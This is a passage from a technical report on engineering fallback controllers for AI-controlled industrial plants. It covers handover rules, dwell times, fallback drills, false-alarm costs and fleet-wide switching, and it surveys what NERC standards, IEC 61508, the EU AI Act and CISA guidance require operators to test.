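Engineers should reset the system's internal state by clearing any accumulated error, as at the end of shadow operation, and restarting the level estimate from a fresh reading. If the policy uses past commands, its history should contain the commands the fallback sent to the pump, not those the AI would have sent.

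Engineers can avoid a jump in commands by returning control to the AI when it and the fallback controller agree. For example, if the float switches are filling the tank at 0.30 m per step, control can pass when the level is 0.20 m below target, because the AI's rule also gives 0.30 m at that level. Engineers can also move gradually from the fallback's command to the AI's, but a gradual change works like a delay, so the plant should be well away from its limits first.

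A delay before returning control to the AI can reduce switching when a link is intermittent. Suppose a faulty link works for 10 minutes, fails for 10 and repeats. If the AI took over whenever the link worked, control would switch six times an hour. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the fallback keeps control until a set release condition is met. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time, a minimum period under the fallback that lets the plant settle.

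The dwell time has to be longer than the time a change takes to pass around the control loop. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), which tested AI agents on a mobile-network testbed, estimated this time at about 7 seconds and set the dwell time at 8. Its test software blocked any run with a dwell time below the estimate. For the tank with 10-minute-old readings and a 5-minute control step, the minimum is about 15 minutes. An hour without faults would be better, because one full swing of the level takes 50 minutes at that delay.

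Damare and colleagues add a check on the plant's state. The AI can return to control only if the plant, at its present rate of change, would take at least a chosen number of steps to reach the point where the monitor would switch again. For example, if a tank's level is rising by 0.10 m per step and engineers want six steps, the level must be at least 0.60 m below that point.

Their system can also retrain the AI while the fallback is in control, with a heavy penalty for any command that would trigger a switch to the fallback. This is useful if the AI made a bad decision. If the cause was a frozen sensor, retraining on its readings could make the policy worse. Any retrained policy needs testing again before it resumes control.

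### Will the fallback and the operators be ready?

A fallback that rarely runs may have a fault nobody has noticed. The float switches, for example, might have corroded since anyone last used them. The F-16 recovery shows that a rarely needed system can work in an emergency, but it is one success, and some backups did not work in the control-centre failures described earlier.

The remedy is to use the fallback regularly. The utility could hand control of the tank to it for two hours every week, when the level is far from both limits. By the rule of three, a year of 52 successful handovers would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%. These drills would also cover only easy conditions, so the utility would need simulated or bench tests of a handover just before the morning peak. A drill can also cause problems itself, as in the NERC case where a failover exercise overloaded a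 communications link.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The ENEOS plant faces this risk with the two valves its operators used to adjust by hand. The agencies recommend training people to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses.

Regular periods of manual control would maintain operators' skill and measure it. For the tank, a supervisor could freeze a copy of the reading on a training screen and time how long each shift takes to find the fault and choose the right command. If the slowest shift takes 35 minutes, the budget should allow 35 minutes instead of 20. Calhoun and Thiry also call for training and drills but report no results from them, so their presentation contains no typical figure.

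Some field evidence suggests that people can manage without their usual systems. At the Polish heat plant, operators restored the controllers without any customer losing heat. But practice can't make up for having too little time to respond. The F-16 student's instructor was watching and ordered a recovery three times by radio, and the automatic system acted at about the time of the third call.

### What do false switches cost?

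A fallback usually performs worse than the AI, so switching unnecessarily tends to reduce performance. In one of Damare and colleagues' simulated grids, the fallback took an average of 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage close to its target, compared with 68 for the neural network. However, the monitor never switched to the fallback during normal operation of the neural network, in 100 runs on each of three grid layouts. A well-trained controller and an accurate monitor can therefore keep unnecessary switches rare, at least in simulation.

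The cost of using the fallback in service depends mainly on how often the alarm goes off falsely. Suppose the tank's AI saves 15% of the pumping cost and each false alarm puts the fallback in charge for two hours. The CUSUM drift alarm described earlier gives a false alarm about every 39 hours of AI control, so the fallback runs for about 5% of the time and the saving falls to just over 14%. The alarm for four identical readings gives one about every four hours of AI control, so the fallback runs for about a third of the time and the saving falls to around 10%.

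The utility can avoid much of that loss by responding more mildly to doubtful alarms. After four identical readings, the system could limit the inflow and check the reading against a second sensor. The fallback would take over only if the sensors disagreed or the reading was still frozen several minutes later.

### Five hundred sites at once

A failed cloud service, a bad software update or a regional communications outage could trigger fallbacks at many sites at once. Suppose a fault freezes the readings of 500 tanks, all in the same state as the one in the time budget. The alarm sounds at 15 minutes, leaving 45 minutes before the tanks overflow. If each tank needs 20 minutes of an operator's attention, five operators can save 10 tanks. Manual control works as a fallback for a few sites, but a large fleet needs automatic fallbacks at each site.

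Automatic fallbacks can also cause large swings in electricity demand if they all act in the same way at once. Suppose each pump uses 30 kW at full power and its consumption is proportional to flow. With all 500 tanks on normal inflow, the pumps draw 10 MW. If the tanks are all at target and every fallback begins by filling, demand jumps to 15 MW, then drops to zero 25 minutes later when the tanks reach their upper switches. After another 25 minutes, all the pumps start again. Real tank levels would differ, but controllers that respond to the same electricity prices would tend to fill and empty the tanks together.

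Starting the fallbacks at random points in their cycles would keep the total power draw near 10 MW, but a tank that is almost empty would have to start filling at once. If the pumps have variable speed, the fallbacks could instead begin at the normal inflow and use the float switches only as limits. The sites' return to AI control also needs to be staggered. With a random extra delay of up to an hour, about 42 of the 500 sites would return in each 5-minute step.

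The attack in Poland is the closest field evidence, since about 30 wind and solar farms lost remote control together and kept generating. It supports fallbacks that continue whatever the plant was already doing. However, no large group of sites suddenly changed its behaviour, so the utility would have to test that case in a simulation of the whole fleet. The test would cut the shared service when the tanks are at similar levels and record total power demand as the sites switch to the fallback and back again.

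## What do guidance and regulation ask operators to test?

The law requires companies that run large power grids to carry out a few of the tests described so far. Regulators wrote these rules for conventional control rooms, but the rules apply whether or not the company uses AI. They do not cover water utilities, data centres or chemical plants. The most detailed official guidance on AI in industrial control covers all of these, but it is voluntary.

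### Rules for large grids

In the United States, NERC writes reliability standards, FERC approves them, and either body can then enforce them. Of these standards, *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) comes closest to requiring a test for communications loss. Companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand must have redundant, separately routed equipment for exchanging data in their main control centre. They must test the redundancy at least every 90 days and, if a test fails, start restoring it within two hours. A real failure in which the backup worked also counts as evidence. NERC sets the same 90-day test for reliability coordinators.

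This test covers only equipment inside the control centre, so a company could pass it every quarter without cutting the link to a substation. The standard does not set how long the backup must carry the traffic. Five years of quarterly tests without a failure is only 20 runs, which is still consistent with a failure rate of 14%. Companies can follow the example tests in NERC's *TOP-001-4 and IRO-002-5 Data Exchange Infrastructure and Testing*, which covers earlier versions of the two standards.

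A second standard, NERC's TOP-010-1 (*Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*), deals with stale data. This version, mandatory in British Columbia since October 2020, requires companies to have criteria for judging the quality of their data, show that quality to operators, and act when bad data affects their assessment of the grid. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), written for a revised version, suggests several criteria, including whether a measurement has gone without an update for "a predetermined time period" that the company chooses.

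Auditors check that the company has a procedure and that staff used it, and they accept dated logs or voice recordings as evidence of use. A procedure that lacks one of the three required parts is a moderate violation, and one that lacks all three is severe. The size of the limit doesn't affect the result. If the standard applied to the tank, its owner could comply with a limit that accepts readings up to 15 minutes old, and the tank would still overflow. A frozen value could also pass.

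TOP-010-1 treats model errors similarly. It requires companies to have criteria for the quality of their analysis, such as how far its results differ from real-time data, but they set the acceptable difference themselves.

In February 2026, FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved a more specific rule on models, MOD-033-3, which requires planners to compare their grid models with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months. The comparison must cover steady power flows and the response to a local disturbance. The order gives no maximum acceptable difference. A companion standard, MOD-026-2, covers models of individual generators and other equipment. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) lists both standards as effective from 1 April 2026, though IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement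 Dates* (2026) shows MOD-026-2 phasing in until April 2029 in Ontario.

The order also defines validation as comparing a simulation with measurements, and verification as comparing a model's structure and settings with the equipment's documentation. Both are necessary. For example, PacifiCorp's model omitted limits on reactive power. When no generator reached its limit, the model could have matched the measurements well, and only verification would have exposed the error.

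MOD-033-3 applies to planning models, whereas PacifiCorp's error was in its operational analysis. Two further standards will require the models that companies submit for operations to be consistent with those they submit for planning, and Texas RE gives 1 April 2029 as the enforcement date. None of these standards is designed for a model that an AI controller has learned from data. A 24-month interval would also be too long for such a model, because a new pump can make it inaccurate within hours.

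State regulators are at an earlier stage. Utility Dive (2026) reports that in September the New York Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their policies and procedures. The commission acknowledged that the extent of AI use in the state's utilities was still unclear. It plans to compare the filings with common AI governance frameworks. The article mentions no required tests.

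### Generators and safety devices

IEEE 1547 is the American technical standard for connecting small generators and batteries to local grids, and it is binding where a state or utility adopts it. It requires this equipment to respond to the voltage and frequency at its own connection point, and normally to disconnect within two seconds if it is accidentally left powering an isolated section of the grid. These responses use local measurements, so they can work without a link to the utility. They are useful protection during an outage, but testing them does not show what a remote AI controller would do if it lost contact with hundreds of batteries.

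Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a device doing its job, such as a switch that stops the tank's pump before an overflow. IEC 61508, the main general standard for electronic devices of this kind, sets numerical targets. For a device that has to act no more than once a year, the probability of failure each time must be below 10% at the lowest safety integrity level and below 1% at the next. By the rule of three, about 30 tests without a failure would support the first figure and about 300 the second. To qualify for a level, a device must also meet the standard's requirements for design and development.

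An AI controller that only chooses the inflow affects how often the safety device must act, though it is not a safety device. In the earlier example, the switch would have to prevent about five overflows a year, which is too many for the once-a-year category.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how to apply functional safety to AI. It distinguishes between AI that carries out a safety function, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI that is separate enough to have no effect on one. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements that a manufacturer could be assessed against.

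### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction describes such components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. It gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure.

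An AI system that stops the tank's pump before an overflow would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether one that only chooses the cheapest time to pump would. Its purpose is not protective, but the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The wording does not name lost messages, frozen readings or worn pumps, but it is broad enough to cover them. Article 9 requires testing against suitable measures and thresholds, which the developer chooses in advance. Both duties fall mainly on the company that supplies the AI rather than the utility that uses it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December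 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure.

### Voluntary advice on AI

The joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published on 3 December 2025 is more practical. Agencies from seven countries wrote it, and it applies to learned controllers as well as large language models. It recommends that operators start on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick changes. They can then move to more realistic set-ups, including hardware-in-the-loop tests. The guidance says they should use the live plant only after enough testing elsewhere.

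The testing section gives no rate of message loss, age of data or size of model error. The guidance does contain some numbers, such as a 25% cut in downtime and an 80% cap on network bandwidth use, but they belong to a hypothetical business case for predicting generator failures.

Drift gets the most attention of the three degraded conditions. The agencies recommend setting safe operating limits that reveal it and comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If the tank's pump developed one real fault a year, operators would have to find it among about 226 false alarms from the CUSUM test.

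The advice on communications loss is less direct. The agencies suggest asking suppliers whether their product can run on site or without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. A utility could test this before acceptance by disconnecting the cloud service for 12 hours on a test bench.

The guidance covers data quality mostly for training data and has no specific test for old or frozen readings. One of its security recommendations could make old readings harder to detect. The agencies prefer plants to push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route into the plant's network. This limits what an intruder can reach, but it would also block the earlier check in which the controller sends the tank a random number and waits for a fresh reading. A plant with this design would need another check, such as a second sensor beside the pump.

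The guidance also recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control and building failsafe mechanisms that let the AI fail without disrupting critical operations. It advises staff to add the AI's possible failures to their safety and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace it. The tank's plan might state that the float switches take over when the newest reading is more than 10 minutes old. A tester could check that rule, but with "revert if performance is poor", staff could disagree during an incident about whether the rule applied.

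The agencies are most cautious about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. Some plants, including ENEOS and Fadhili, already give AI more control than this, and faults as fast as the Wyoming voltage collapse leave no time for human approval.

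The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Status | Communications loss | Stale telemetry | Model-plant mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP-001-6 | Binding on large grid operators | Redundancy test every 90 days | No specific test | No specific test |
| TOP-010-1 | Binding on large grid operators | Covered only through missing data | Company sets the limit | Company sets criteria for its analysis |
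| MOD-033-3 | Binding on grid planners | Not covered | Not covered | Comparison every 24 months |
| IEEE 1547 | Binding where adopted | Local responses continue | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 for safety components | General duty of resilience | General duty of resilience | General duty of resilience |
| Joint guidance | Voluntary | Failsafes and questions for suppliers | General advice on data quality | Monitoring for drift |

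### Should regulators set minimum tests?

Most of the numbers in the grid standards specify how often a company must test, not how severe the fault should be. A regulator could also specify severity, for example by requiring every AI controller to withstand a 60-minute communications outage, readings 10 minutes old and a 10% error in its model of the plant.

A common minimum for testing would stop owners from choosing only tests they expected to pass. It would also let buyers compare two controllers on the same faults, and let an inspector who did not know the plant check the result. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" to guide regulation of AI in critical infrastructure. A bright line could be a numerical limit or a rule, such as a ban on using language models for safety decisions.

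The main objection is that the same fault can be trivial at one plant and disastrous at another. If the pump stops, a 60-minute outage empties the tank from its target level. The same outage would lower the level by only 24 cm in a tank with 10 times the area serving the same customers. A minimum can also become the only test anyone runs, even where real outages last much longer.

Some compulsory tests could also be dangerous. MOD-026-2 requires owners of certain equipment to supply detailed models of its very fast electrical behaviour, but exempts older facilities whose manufacturers no longer support such models. Six grid operators objected that planners could not assess their systems properly without these models. NERC replied that owners would have to deliberately stress working equipment to build them, which could threaten the grid. FERC kept the exemption, partly because planners could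 use generic models. NERC's argument would also apply to a rule that made a utility cut communications to a live plant, but not to one that required the test in simulation.

Industry has resisted much milder rules. In comments published by NERC (2015), one respondent called the draft data-quality standards "micro-managing", although they mainly required companies to have procedures. FERC describes its reliability standards as objective-based, leaving companies to choose the approach that best suits their systems. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito AI Readiness Framework* (2026) also favours tailoring and gives electric utilities a method that starts from the consequences of failure.

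Regulators could instead fix the test method and let the limits vary by plant. ERIGrid 2.0's *Test Case 23*, a test of backup communications for smart grids, already does this by checking delay, packet loss and downtime against limits from the application or a technical standard. Similarly, in IEC 61508 the hazard determines the safety level, which determines the permitted failure rate.

For communications loss, a rule might require a simulated outage twice as long as the plant takes to reach a limit without control, or as long as the longest outage its network has had, whichever is longer. The tank's minimum would be 100 minutes, or eleven and a half hours if its network had suffered the longest outage in NERC's records. For stale data, the owner could increase the age of the readings until control failed, which happens at 15 minutes for the tank, and show that the fallback takes over sooner.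 An inspector could check both results without first deciding what was safe for every plant.

Such a rule would also need to require tests that combine faults. The tank's controller would meet separate minimums for each condition, whether national or plant-specific, even though it fails when old readings and a strong pump occur together.
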